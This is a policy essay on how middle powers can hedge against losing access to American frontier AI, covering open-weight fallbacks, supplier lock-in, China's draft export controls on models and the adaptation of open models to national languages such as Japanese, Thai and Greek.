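They call the combination of fast progress and a large gap "Chokepoint World". In this scenario, a few companies build systems that others can't easily copy. The companies learn to block distillation, which is training a weaker model on a stronger one's output, so followers lose a cheap way to catch up. The United States keeps its lead in chips and pulls further ahead of China. It then has the ability and a reason to keep the best models from foreigners, and p and d rise while f falls.

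The hedge may still be worth its price there, but it covers little of the loss. With p = 0.5, d = 1, f = 0.1 and V = $10 billion, the fallback saves an average of $500 million a year and leaves an average annual loss of $4.5 billion. Winter-Levy and colleagues suggest that some countries would do better to find a position in the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off.

Of the other scenarios, "Transform or Die" seems to fit fast progress with a small gap, "Tiered Access" slow progress with a large gap, and "Adopt for Advantage" slow progress with a small gap. If progress is fast and the gap is small, open-weight models make good fallbacks, although a stored copy soon becomes outdated. If progress is slow and the gap is large, the fallback is weak but doesn't get much worse from year to year. If progress is slow and the gap is small, f is close to 1, but many users would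 already have moved to cheap open-weight models and would hardly notice a cut-off. The hedge is probably most useful between these extremes, when American models are good enough to pay for and open ones are good enough to replace them for a few months. Winter-Levy and colleagues add that speed and gap are not fully independent and that the world may move from one scenario to another.

An open-weight fallback also doesn't help when access to American models is delayed. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* reports that a handful of American firms had a two-month head start with the most capable model by late May, and that an executive order gives the US government access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before release. A foreign company using models two months behind those of its American rivals gains nothing by switching to an open-weight model that is eight months behind.

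### Whether to rely on imports

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that middle powers should focus on securing American frontier models through long-term agreements. He doubts that open models are a reliable substitute, because American companies struggle to earn money from models they give away and Chinese companies may stop publishing theirs once other countries depend on them. With weaker AI, firms could lose markets to foreign rivals and governments could lose to better-equipped attackers.

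Leicht distinguishes three risks for countries that import AI. Suppliers may raise prices, as software companies do, which importers can guard against by keeping the option to switch. Suppliers may also ration computing power, much as OPEC restricts oil, which importers can guard against by buying from several countries and companies. In the worst case, an exporter could cut off supply altogether, as Russia did with gas. Leicht thinks a country would go broke if it prepared for this by running its whole economy on its own models. As more limited insurance, he recommends secure domestic systems for national security and a shared fallback from a company such as Mistral, whose models trail the frontier.

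He writes that "you can't stockpile AI capability", which is true of computing power but only partly true of models, since a government can store weights. He also calls a complete cut-off a "nuclear option" that would ruin the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. The June cut-off was partial, but it suggests that the threshold for restricting access is lower than he implies. The US government withdrew two leading models from its allies over what was apparently a security flaw, and reversed most of the decision within three weeks.

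Leicht's later essay *Alliance Engine* proposes a closer partnership in which American laboratories would supply the models, while Europe would supply industrial data, engineering knowledge and sites for data centres. Each side would then need the other too much to break the deal. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, replies that this is "just more dependency, moved down a level from the cloud into the factory". In her view, once a factory's machines and an American model work as one, whoever controls the combined system will take most of the profit. She thinks Europe has already lost this contest for control in cloud computing and will lose again unless it builds its own computing and software.

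Leicht and Caffarra disagree partly about how much frontier models matter. Leicht expects small differences in capability to decide which firms win, while Caffarra notes that the evidence against small, specialised models comes from the frontier laboratories. They also disagree about whether mutual dependence would protect Europe. The June episode supports Caffarra, because Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to keep serving foreigners and the government overruled it. A contract with an American laboratory, or a data centre in Europe, would not obviously have helped, since the order bound the supplier wherever its customers were. But the exemptions of 26 June show that the US government will make exceptions for partners it trusts, which gives Leicht's agreements some value if that government is a party to them.

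Caffarra's objection is about profit as well as access, so it would still apply even if no American government ever cut anyone off again. A fallback model in a government data centre would not solve the profit problem, though it might help a little in negotiations, because a customer with a usable alternative can refuse a bad price.

### Sovereign models as an always-on fallback

*Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, tries to make the strongest case for state-backed laboratories in middle powers, although the taskforce had decided that a British model was a poor use of public money. The essay accepts that access to American frontier models should remain the priority. The laboratories would try to improve on the best open models, providing an "always-on fallback" whenever American access became severely limited.

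The essay's main reason for a country to have its own laboratory is that companies may stop releasing open models. Meta did not publish its Muse Spark model, partly because the model crossed the company's safety thresholds. American companies that do publish weights keep their open models less capable than their closed ones. Chinese companies may go on publishing, but a government can't easily rule out hidden behaviour in a Chinese model that it wants to use for national security. If the releases stop, a country with its own laboratory can still update its fallback, which a country that only stores other people's weights can't do.

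The essay compares this to South Korean steel. In 1969 the World Bank advised South Korea against building a steel industry because it had no comparative advantage in it. By 1981 the Bank was calling POSCO the world's most efficient steelmaker. The comparison would be weak if the aim were to catch up with OpenAI, since the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. It is stronger for a model that stays a year behind, because better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months.

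Leicht worries that a government that has spent a few hundred million dollars on such a laboratory may assume the problem is solved, put off negotiating for American access and push ministries to use the inferior domestic model. He would support these laboratories only if they got limited help and no protection from foreign competitors. This seems a sensible condition for a fallback, because making officials use a worse model every day would cause the harm of losing American access while better models were still available.

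In an interview with Tom Reed a week after the June letter, Leicht argued that allied democracies should build frontier models together, for about $500 billion over four years. This is hard to reconcile with *Import Imperatives*, which says that middle powers can't build frontier AI. Even if the joint models could fully replace American ones, protection against a 19-day cut-off every five years would justify spending $125 billion a year only if the members' AI use were worth about $12 trillion a year. If the cut-off lasted a year and was equally likely, that use would need to be worth $625 billion a year.

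## Avoiding lock-in to the United States or China

Lock-in is dependence on one supplier that has become too costly to leave. Unlike a sudden cut-off, it builds up over years while the supplier keeps selling, and it gives the supplier power over prices and terms even if access never ends. Suppose a health service plans five years ahead and would have to spend $40 million to switch to a rival's AI system. Its current supplier can then charge up to $8 million a year more than the rival before switching would save money. Open weights can make switching much cheaper, but nearly all the best open models come from the United States and China, the two countries that middle powers want to depend on less.

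### Where lock-in forms

An AI service runs on a "stack" of technology layers. A customer can become dependent on a supplier at any layer, and open weights help more at some layers than at others.

| Layer | What makes leaving costly | What open weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Software written for one maker's chips | Other chipmakers can adapt the model to their hardware, but the government still has to buy chips from somebody |
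| Cloud | Proprietary interfaces, data formats and staff who know only one system | Another host can run the same model, or the government can run it at home |
| Model family | Instructions, tests and fine-tuning that suit one model | The holder can keep an old version for as long as it likes, but its fine-tuning doesn't carry over to another family |
| Tools | Software for training, running and connecting models | Little directly, though many tools for open models are open source too |
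| Standards | Formats and rules that other firms and agencies build on | Little, and wide use of one family can deepen the dependence |

Open weights reduce lock-in most in the cloud layer. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open-Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists seven companies that offered paid access to the model from its release day. A customer who dislikes one host's prices can use the same model through another. But six of the seven are American, so customers have less choice if they want a host outside the United States.

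Lock-in is harder to avoid with chips, because much AI software depends on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, explain that once a developer publishes a model's weights, Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to it directly. That gives buyers a second source of chips, though a weaker one. According to DeepSeek's founder, it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. Switching from Nvidia to Huawei also replaces a middle power's dependence on the United States with dependence on China.

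Open models can also create lock-in, which the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) divides into vertical and horizontal. Vertical lock-in spreads down the stack when a country adopts a model and then buys the cloud service or chips that suit it. Huawei, for example, has marketed DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud service in South Africa and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa. Horizontal lock-in spreads up the stack as firms and ministries build applications around one model family or its standards. The Chinese law professor Zhang Huibin hopes for this, and in a paper that Cheung and Wang quote, he predicts that countries using Chinese models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. So far this is one academic's prediction, and a ministry can download Qwen to summarise letters without adopting any Chinese rules.

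### Specialising, aligning, sharing and hedging

One of the four strategies Chatham House sets out for middle powers is to specialise, which means trying to become indispensable at one point in the supply chain. The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan has TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker. A country that specialises still depends on foreign models, but other countries also depend on it. DeepMind might have given Britain such a position, but Google bought it in 2014 for more than $500 million, and Chatham House now considers the sale a major strategic loss.

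A country that aligns with one superpower accepts lock-in in return for access and investment, as the United Arab Emirates did when it became the first foreign partner in the American Stargate project. Chatham House calls this a bet that the superpower will stay willing and able to provide access. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic's foreign users showed how quickly that willingness can change.

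Countries can pool their money, computers and buying power, as EU members do in their joint supercomputing programme. They can also hedge by buying from several suppliers and building their own systems only where independence matters most. Japan, for example, uses Nvidia chips and American clouds but also pays for Japanese-language models for government services.

Open-weight models matter most for hedging, because a national team can adapt several of them without a contract with any developer. Hedging still requires officials to write interoperability into their contracts and engineers to make American clouds, Chinese hardware and domestic models work together. Washington, Beijing and Brussels may all become suspicious of a country that buys from everyone. Chatham House thinks hedging suits countries such as Singapore and Japan, which can afford the extra cost and face no immediate threat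 to their existence.

Governments can combine alignment with hedging. The United Arab Emirates is aligned with the United States but built K2-Think on Alibaba's Qwen, which the developers could download without signing an agreement with the company. That probably made this small hedge easier to reconcile with the American partnership.

### Control through adaptation

The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former British prime minister, argues that governments worry too much about who makes the largest models. It expects most of the value to come from the work between a frontier model and its final users, where engineers fine-tune, compress and test models and connect them to other software. Governments can influence this work because they hold public data, write procurement rules and run many of the offices that will use the models. The institute advises against training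 national models from scratch because they soon fall behind.

Ukraine's acting digital minister, Oleksandr Bornyakov, goes further in the foreword, writing that Ukraine chose Google's open-weight Gemma for its national language model because "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer, not paying for a black box". Ukraine could use such a model in its government app, Diia, which has more than 23 million users and is due to get an AI assistant that carries out official services.

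If Ukraine switched from Gemma to another base model, it could still use its datasets, tests and engineers' skills. It would have to repeat the training, though, because the fine-tuned weights are adjustments to Gemma's own parameters. Repeating a short fine-tuning run would cost a modest amount, but repeating months of continued pretraining would cost much more. Ukraine can keep using the version of Gemma it holds, which Google cannot take back, but Google decides whether there will be another Gemma and how good it will be.

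One of the institute's examples fits its argument poorly. The institute attributes much of the success of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to the tools around the model. But Anthropic owns both the tools and the closed model, so the example suggests that frontier developers can also take over the adaptation work. This is close to Caffarra's objection about who profits.

### Who supplies the base models

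In the CNAS index, 23 projects build on somebody else's model. Together they disclose 36 uses of a base model, which Chavez breaks down in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*.

| Base model | Developer | Uses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta (United States) | 14 | 39% |
| Mistral and Mixtral | Mistral AI (France) | 7 | 19% |
| Gemma | Google (United States) | 6 | 17% |
| Qwen | Alibaba (China) | 5 | 14% |
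| Whisper | OpenAI (United States) | 3 | 8% |
| Other | – | 1 | 3% |

The three American families account for 23 of the 36 uses, or 64 per cent. Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, Indonesia's Sahabat-AI, Greece's Krikri and Chile's Latam-GPT all build on Llama. The average project uses about 1.6 base models, so some teams are already spreading their risk. That average slightly overstates the spread because it includes Whisper, which transcribes speech and can't replace a text model.

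The index has no new Mistral-based project after Poland's PLLuM in February 2025, even though Mistral looks like the natural choice for a government that wants to avoid both superpowers and European politicians talked a great deal about AI sovereignty that year. New European projects increasingly trained models from scratch instead. Morocco, however, has since agreed to develop models with Mistral in Arabic, Darija and Amazigh.

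Use of Qwen grew while use of Mistral stalled. Singapore's SEA-LION was the only project in the index that used Qwen before 2025. Four more followed in 2025, one in each quarter: two in Thailand, one in Uganda, and K2-Think, which the Emirati university MBZUAI and the company G42 built on Qwen 2.5. The rise may have been steeper, because the index seems to date SEA-LION by the programme's launch in 2023, whereas Cheung and Wang describe Singapore's Qwen-based model as recent. Chavez calculates that at one new project every three months, Chinese models could supply about a quarter of new government builds by the end of 2027, though five projects are a small basis for extrapolation.

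Chinese models are much more popular in the wider market. The Tony Blair Institute reported in February 2026 that they made up 50 to 60 per cent of recent adoption of new open models, against 25 to 30 per cent for American ones. Developers have published more than 100,000 adaptations of Qwen on Hugging Face. Governments may lag behind this trend because many chose a base model when Llama was the obvious choice, or because they trust Chinese models less.

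China clearly led in the quality of open-weight models for most of 2026. In August, four of the five best were Chinese, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland. Two American models released in October, Muse Spark Open and Beam, narrowed the gap. Beam is the first model from the start-up Reflection. Lambert (2026) writes in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without these two, more than twenty Chinese models would be better than the best Western one. He thinks they roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models, though Muse Spark Open is still behind Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.3. He also finds that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of the same size and performance. A government that wants an American base model now has a reasonable option again, provided it can accept the licence.

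### How Meta and Alibaba have tightened supply

Meta and Alibaba have both kept their best models closed. In the spring of 2026, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said that Muse Spark "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". In tests before safeguards were added, the model's chemical and biological capabilities had exceeded Meta's high-risk threshold. The decision worried developers who had built on Llama. Meta partly reversed it on 15 October, when it published Muse Spark Open with extra safety training. Lambert thinks this is probably an adjusted Muse Spark 1.2, although version 1.3 was already out. Days earlier, Meta had launched Muse Wonder, a stronger model that it kept closed.

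The licence is restrictive too. Anyone who uses Muse Spark Open in a product has to display "Built with Muse", and a company that makes more than $20 million a month needs a separate agreement with Meta before deploying the model commercially. The terms also cover adapted versions and the model's output, so a team can't be sure it is allowed to generate training text for its own national model. A ministry could run the model in its own offices, because internal use is allowed, but a national telecoms company would have to negotiate before selling a service. Lambert expects many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations, but a public body can hardly rely on that.

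Alibaba has moved in the same direction. On 16 November it launched the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen4-Max only as a service. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships, though Alibaba had already kept Qwen 3 Max closed. Chinese media reported a dispute inside the company in January, in which the technical team wanted to publish all the weights and managers cared more about API revenue. Even the open models may become less free. *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (TechNode, 2026) describes a plan to take a share of what large commercial users earn with the next open-weight Qwen.

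### China's draft export controls

Commercial motives are enough to explain these closures, but the Chinese government is now considering restrictions too. In July 2026 the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and its Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that Chinese companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Twenty-three of them concern AI, namely large models, agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), computing clusters and information processing.

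The ministries would ban exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and require licences for the other 26. The proposed bans include AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, according to the state news agency Xinhua's account of the ministry's explanation (Xie and Huang, 2026). *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) also lists, among the bans, the core technology of models trained on key sensitive state data and of agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. The licence list includes AI-assisted searches for software vulnerabilities and, according to the Chinese business outlet Caixin (2026), models of two trillion parameters or more. Kimi K3 and Qwen4-Max are above that threshold, but the Qwen models that governments have adapted so far are far below it.

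The treatment of a model on the licence list would depend on how it reaches foreign users.

| Route abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | No control |
| New open-source release | Automatic licence |
| Installation on a foreign customer's own computers | Licence needed |
| Installation on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence may apply |
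| Use through an API, website, app or online software service | No control |
| Lightweight version on a user's device | No control |

With an automatic licence, the ministry approves the export almost as soon as the company reports it. Kimi K3 is already public, so its weights would stay outside the controls despite their size. A successor of the same size would need an automatic licence before Moonshot AI could publish it. It is less clear how the ministries would treat a general-purpose model that was very good at writing malicious code. Such a model might fall under one of the bans.

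The draft rules would make it harder for a middle power to run a closed Chinese model at home. Alibaba would need a licence to install Qwen4-Max in a foreign government's data centre, but not to sell that government access through an API. The rules would therefore favour the arrangement that leaves the customer most dependent. Open release is the main exception, and its simplified licensing suggests that Beijing wants open releases to continue.

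Cheung and Wang give good reasons why China would keep releasing open models. China is short of computing power (DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that it has only 5 per cent of America's), and open release lets developers around the world help improve its models. It also gives Chinese chipmakers widely used models to design for. A manager at Z.AI said that American customers would not accept a Chinese company's API, so openness was its only way into their market. These reasons could weaken if China got more chips or its companies needed revenue more. In May, the legal scholar Chen Bing suggested security reviews and export controls for frontier open-source technology, with little or no publication of the most sensitive work.

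Since 16 October, Chinese exporters have had to register before they sell or license any of the listed technologies to foreigners, or let a foreign owner take control of them. The requirement also covers exports that had started but were not complete, and it lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

The public consultation closed on 15 November. The ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue by early December 2026, so the terms could still change. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke concludes that Beijing isn't cutting off the supply of open models now but is making clear that it can. That seems right, because a procedure that approves every open release today would need only a small change to refuse some of them.

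### American moves against Chinese open models

Washington could also disrupt the supply of Chinese models. Kimi K3's release in July reopened a debate there about whether open-weight models should face restrictions like those on advanced chips, according to the risk consultancy AKE's *China* (2026). Independent evaluators had placed K3 third among all model families on several combined benchmarks. By late July the discussion had shifted towards bans by country of origin and labels showing a model's origin. None of these ideas seems to have become a general rule, and the White House left open-weight AI off its August list of critical technologies.

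Cheung and Wang argue that the United States has no legal tool for controlling published weights. This is true of weights already on a Danish server, but a ban could still apply to the American sites and hosts through which many foreigners download and run models. Washington could also make avoiding Chinese models a condition of partnership, which would put the Emirates in a difficult position over K2-Think.

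### Whether Chinese models replace one dependence with another

Critics of Chinese open models often say that a country which adopts them replaces dependence on one foreign power with dependence on another. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) agree that wide adoption may change who relies on whom, but urge policymakers to examine how people deploy the models. This matters because a country's exposure varies greatly between deployments.

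A ministry that uses Qwen4-Max through Alibaba's API is as exposed to losing access as one that uses Claude. If it runs Kimi K3 on its own computers instead, neither Beijing nor Washington can stop it from using the model. Hidden flaws in the model aside, the ministry then depends only on things it has not yet received, such as the next version, security fixes, technical support and new tools.

The effects of losing those things are gradual, because the ministry's model keeps working while it goes out of date. The size of the loss depends on how good the next best open family is and how much adaptation the ministry has to redo. If Chinese companies had stopped publishing in September 2026, more than twenty existing Chinese models would have been better than the next best family. If they had stopped a month later, the ministry could have switched to Muse Spark Open and lost much less.

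A country that uses Chinese weights depends on China for improvements, as critics argue, but keeping its own copy of a model leaves it much less dependent than using a hosted service would. This dependence grows if a government builds hundreds of applications around one model family and employs nobody who could move them to another. A government can guard against this by regularly testing a second family and keeping its training data in a format that works with any model.

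A harder problem is that both superpowers might restrict their models at once. Hedging between them works best if their decisions are independent, but they share some worries. The ability of Anthropic's Mythos to assist cyberattacks alarmed both Beijing and Washington, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). In September the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. If both concluded that the most capable models were too dangerous to publish, a ministry with one American and one Chinese supplier would stop getting new versions from either.

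### A "third stack"

A "third stack" would consist of computers, models and tools that middle powers own together and that neither Washington nor Beijing controls. Chatham House describes growing interest in a jointly governed model or infrastructure project that follows the example of Airbus, which European countries created to compete with the dominant aircraft makers. Pooling resources would spread the cost and make it harder to isolate any one member.

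A complete third stack is out of reach for now because the members would still need Nvidia's chips or something comparable, and Chatham House notes that EU countries remain overwhelmingly dependent on American clouds and frontier models. Airbus buys engines from American companies, so a consortium can succeed commercially without full independence, but an American export order could still affect it. An AI model can be out of date within a year, while an airliner sells for decades, so an AI consortium would have to agree on designs quickly and pay for each new generation. At the frontier, that could cost the $500 billion in Leicht's proposal. The members would also have to settle who hosts the computers and whose companies get the work.

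A smaller version is more plausible. Governments could jointly fund a base model well below the frontier, share the tests and tools for adapting it, and buy computing power together. Publishing the weights would solve one of the partnership's hardest problems, because every member would keep a working copy if the others quarrelled or the host government changed its mind. But countries that had paid nothing could also use the model, so the consortium might have to reserve something else for its members, such as time on the shared computers. The Tony Blair Institute proposes pooling purchasing power through common standards instead of building a new model.

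Middle powers might also get much of the benefit without a consortium. Japan, India, Germany and South Korea are all funding models trained from scratch, and Chavez points out that every one they publish adds to the supply for everybody else. A Danish team could then choose from Korean, French and German weights as well as American and Chinese ones. At first these models would replace American or Chinese ones only in less demanding work. Mistral Large 4 may be the strongest candidate from a middle power, but Mistral had not released the weights when it announced the model in October.

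## Adapting open models to national languages

Many government projects that build on another developer's weights, such as Greece's Krikri and Indonesia's Sahabat-AI, aim to improve a model in a national language. General models perform worse in some languages than in others, and some ways to fix this require access to the weights. But the best closed models have also improved in many languages, and they easily outperform the national models in some tests.

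### Why general models are weaker in some languages

The simplest cause of open models' weaker performance in national languages is a shortage of training text. English accounts for about 40 per cent of the documents in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, but about 90 per cent of those Meta used to train Llama 2. Few developers disclose how much of their training data is in English. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) estimated the share for popular open-weight models by having each write 100,000 random passages and counting the languages. English made up a far larger share of the passages than of the web. The bias also affects tasks that have little to do with language. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model, solved 96 per cent of a set of school maths problems in English but only 78 per cent of the same problems in Japanese.

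Common tests can hide such weaknesses, because researchers often write them in English and then translate them. MMLU, a widely used exam-style test, has questions on American history and law, so a good score on a Thai translation is weak evidence that a model can answer questions about Thai law accurately.

Models also process some languages less efficiently. A program called a tokeniser splits text into pieces called tokens, using a fixed vocabulary that the developer builds from sample text. If the sample is mostly English, a common English word usually becomes one token, while a word in another language usually becomes several. Such a tokeniser can split the single Japanese character for "cat" into three tokens, none of which means anything alone.

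Developers usually charge by the token, and a model can handle only a limited number of tokens at once, known as its context. For a given text, let

P = tokens in the local language ÷ tokens in English.

Researchers call the ratio of the tokens a text needs in another language to those it needs in English the tokenisation premium. At the same price per token, the cost of processing a text rises in proportion to the premium, and the context holds proportionally less text. If the premium is 3, a report that takes 40,000 tokens in English takes 120,000 in the local language. At $2.50 per million tokens, the English version costs 10 cents to process and the local version costs 30 cents. A context of 128,000 tokens holds three such reports in English but only one in the local language. A ministry that runs its own model doesn't pay by the token, but it needs more computing time and waits longer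 for answers.

In 2023, researchers found that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in another language as in English, according to *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026). This ratio, called the premium, has since fallen a lot for some languages. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) reports that Hindi's premium was 4.8 with GPT-4's tokeniser and 1.6 with that of its successor, GPT-4o.

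Open models don't consistently have lower tokenisation premiums than closed ones. For Bengali, *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) found a premium of about 1.6 with GPT-4o and 4.5 with the open-weight Qwen2.5 and Mistral models. For languages in the Ethiopic script, such as Amharic, *The African Language Tax* (2026) found the reverse, with a premium of 7.4 for OpenAI's newer tokeniser and 2.5 for Google's open-weight Gemma 4. Each Gemma token also cost about a sixth as much, so processing the same text was roughly nineteen times cheaper. The choice of base model matters as much as whether it is open. *M-GATE* (2026) found that the worst premium for any script was 3.4 with Google's tokeniser, while Khmer had a premium of about 13 with Mistral's and NVIDIA's.

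### How a team adapts a model

A team starts by choosing a base model with a suitable licence and size, some ability in the language and, ideally, an efficient tokeniser. It may then extend the vocabulary. *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation* (Fujii, Nakamura and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team behind Japan's Swallow models did this to Llama 2, adding 11,176 Japanese characters and word pieces to the original 32,000 tokens. Each token has a list of numbers in the model's input and output layers, and the team set each new token's list to the average of the lists for the pieces it replaced. Their Japanese text then took 56 per cent fewer tokens, so more than twice as much of it fitted in the same context. Extending the vocabulary hurt scores only in summarising.

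Teams then continue pretraining the model on local text, which can damage what it learned before, an effect called forgetting. To limit this, they mix in data like that used in the original training. Fujii and colleagues trained the Swallow models on about 100 billion tokens, 90 per cent Japanese and 10 per cent English. Even so, average English scores fell by 5 points for the smallest model and 2 for the largest.

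Developers then fine-tune the model to follow instructions (instruction tuning), usually with sample questions and answers in the local language. Finally, native speakers should test the model. They are involved in every stage of writing the questions for SEA-HELM, Singapore's test suite, which uses original local-language material where possible because translated questions often sound unnatural and lose local references.

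Only some of these steps need the weights.

| Step | Can a customer of a closed model do it? |
|---|---|
| Choosing a base | Only among the models on sale |
| Extending the vocabulary | No, because it changes the model's input and output layers |
| Continued pretraining | Only if the developer agrees to do it or hand over access |
| Instruction tuning | Often, through the provider's fine-tuning service |
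| Testing by native speakers | Yes |

A fine-tuning service can teach a model the tone of a Greek tax office, but it may not make up for a lack of Greek in pretraining. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) describes an attempt to train two related models to reason in Japanese. Both received fine-tuning and rewards for using Japanese, but only one had also received continued pretraining on Japanese text. That model switched fully to Japanese within a few hundred training steps, while the other, Qwen3-8B, still reasoned in English after about 15,000. This difference matters more if Japanese officials need to check the model's reasoning than if they only want a good answer in Japanese.

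A closed provider can carry out every step itself, as OpenAI did when it improved its tokeniser for Hindi, and its customers benefit without doing any work. But speakers of a small language have to wait until a foreign company thinks they are worth the effort.

### SEA-LION

AI Singapore, a national research programme, has built versions of its SEA-LION models on Llama, Gemma and Qwen. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes the latest version, which builds on NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3 models. The team trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 150 billion tokens and a 120-billion-parameter model on 33.5 billion tokens. The data combined questions and answers in regional languages with code, mathematics and translations in both directions between English and local languages.

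For instruction tuning, the team had each model write its own answers while a much larger Nemotron model scored them token by token. The smaller model learned what the larger one would have written at each point. The team then merged the result with NVIDIA's own tuned model. This merge may also have helped preserve older skills.

The table shows SEA-HELM scores for the larger model, averaged over eight runs. A score of zero means no better than guessing.

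| Language | Nemotron 3 Super (base) | SEA-LION v4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 5.0 | 31.4 |
| Tamil | 21.8 | 56.4 |
| Vietnamese | 55.3 | 70.4 |
| Thai | 56.6 | 68.7 |
| Malay | 68.7 | 73.3 |
| Filipino | 66.9 | 71.0 |
| Indonesian | 70.8 | 73.1 |
| Average | 49.3 | 63.4 |

The gains are largest in Burmese and Tamil, where the base model was weakest, and small in Indonesian, where it was already strong. The smaller model gained much less, about 5 points on average. Its Thai score was no better than that of the Nemotron model it started from, and its knowledge score in Malay fell by 8 points. Since the larger model was trained on less than a quarter as much new text, the amount of local data can't be the only factor.

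The team kept NVIDIA's tokeniser because replacing it would have meant changing the pretrained input and output layers. For Khmer, Lao and Tamil, this tokeniser produces about five times as many tokens as the previous SEA-LION tokeniser. A fixed training budget therefore covers less text in those languages, and the team suspects that adding data may bring diminishing returns. The team could have fixed this because they had access to the weights, but they left it for later.

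A government may also publish an adapted model so that people in other countries can run it. Singapore's SEA-LION supports Malay and Tamil, which are official languages there, but also Burmese, Thai and Vietnamese, whose speakers mostly live elsewhere. Those speakers can run the model themselves only because Singapore releases the weights.

### Swallow and Krikri

The first Swallow models show the trade-off most clearly. Continued pretraining raised the largest model's average score in Japanese from 48.3 to 55.3, but lowered its English average from 62.7 to 60.4. The biggest gains were on questions that require knowledge of Japan, with the score on one set of encyclopaedia questions rising from 52.6 to 69.6.

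Researchers at the Institute of Science Tokyo and AIST, a national laboratory, released the newest Swallow models in February 2026. The Swallow Project's *GPT-OSS Swallow* (2026) describes those based on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. OpenAI had published gpt-oss only after instruction tuning, so the team had no base model to start from. It added worked solutions to its 400 billion tokens of training text to protect gpt-oss's reasoning skills. Nearly half of the text was Japanese web pages.

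On a test of knowledge about Japan, the larger model scored 11.4 points higher than gpt-oss-120b, and the smaller one scored 13 points higher than gpt-oss-20b. The larger model also gained 15 points on an American mathematics competition but lost 8.6 points on graduate-level science questions in English. The team hasn't found the cause of the drop and suspects that its test settings may have contributed.

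Independent tests of Japanese models have been less favourable. *JOR-Bench* (2026) tested Qwen3 and its Swallow adaptations on planning and scheduling problems of the kind that companies solve with mathematical software. In Japanese, the larger Swallow model averaged 7 points below unmodified Qwen3, although it scored 26 points higher on one of the five test sets. The smaller Swallow model averaged 24 points below. Takase and Honda found that another company's Japanese adaptation of Qwen2.5 gained 16 points on encyclopaedia questions about Japan, but its score on Japanese school maths fell from 76 to 33. Its English maths score rose slightly, so a general loss of mathematical ability doesn't explain the fall.

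Greece's Krikri, which has 8 billion parameters, is a European example. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) tested about 80 models in 13 languages with general questions and questions about local culture, each in English and in the local language. Comparing the results made it possible to separate poor command of a language from lack of local knowledge. If Krikri has a 50 per cent chance of answering a question about Greek culture correctly in English, its chance in Greek is about 60 per cent. An average general model with the same chance in English would have about a 44 per cent chance in Greek.

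Krikri still did worse in Greek than in English on general questions, but the gap was smaller than for the general models. Two Greek models and a Polish one also seemed to have gained local knowledge, while a Persian and an Arabic model seemed to have gained mostly fluency. These comparisons are with the average of other models, not each model's own base, so they only roughly measure the effect of adaptation.

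### National models against closed ones

*SEA-LION-v4.8* compares its models only with NVIDIA's, so a Thai ministry can't use it to choose between SEA-LION and ChatGPT. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) made that kind of comparison with older models in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, using questions from citizenship tests, school exams and civil service exams. GPT-4o won by a wide margin in all three languages below.

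| Language of the exam | National or regional model | Its open-weight base | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | HyperClovaX: 72% | – | 88% |
| Thai | Typhoon: 46% | Llama 3 8B: 47% | 73% |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3: 61% | Llama 3 8B: 62% | 95% |

Comparing Typhoon and Nordic-Llama3 with GPT-4o is somewhat unfair, since they have only 8 billion parameters and Nordic-Llama3 comes from Sweden, not Norway. It is more worrying that they did no better than their base model, Llama 3, on questions about Thai and Norwegian society. Both were also two to three times as easy as it was to trick into giving harmful answers, so they seem to have lost some of their safety training.

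Native speakers' ratings were more mixed. They rated Typhoon's answers to questions about Thai customs 3 out of 5 for fluency, against 1 for Llama 3 and 4 for GPT-4o. The adaptation had improved Typhoon's Thai, even though its exam score hadn't changed. In Korean, HyperClovaX and GPT-4o scored nearly the same for fluency. GPT-4o scored higher for cultural fit when answering questions, while HyperClovaX scored higher when continuing a Korean novel. The study had only 15 raters for six languages, so small differences mean little.

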